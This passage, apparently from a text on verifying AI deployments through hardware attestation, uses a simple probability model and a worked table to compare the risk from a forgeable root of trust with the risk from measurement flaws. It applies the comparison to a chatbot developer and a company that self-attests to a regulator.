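Which weakness deserves attention first depends on how likely each one is. Let *r* be the chance that someone can forge reports from the root, and *m* the chance of a serious flaw in the measurement or the connection. If the two are independent, the chance that a valid report is misleading for either reason is

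1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*)

The values of *r* and *m* here are only illustrations:

| Situation | Chance now | After halving *m* | After halving *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rents from a guarded cloud (*r* = 0.05, *m* = 0.3) | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.318 |
| Company attests on its own servers (*r* = 0.9, *m* = 0.3) | 0.930 | 0.915 | 0.615 |

The finance chatbot's developer, who falls in the first row, would help users more by measuring every setting, publishing the code and fixing the connection than by looking for a better root. A company trying to convince a regulator with reports from its own servers would gain little from the same work until someone else controlled access to the hardware.
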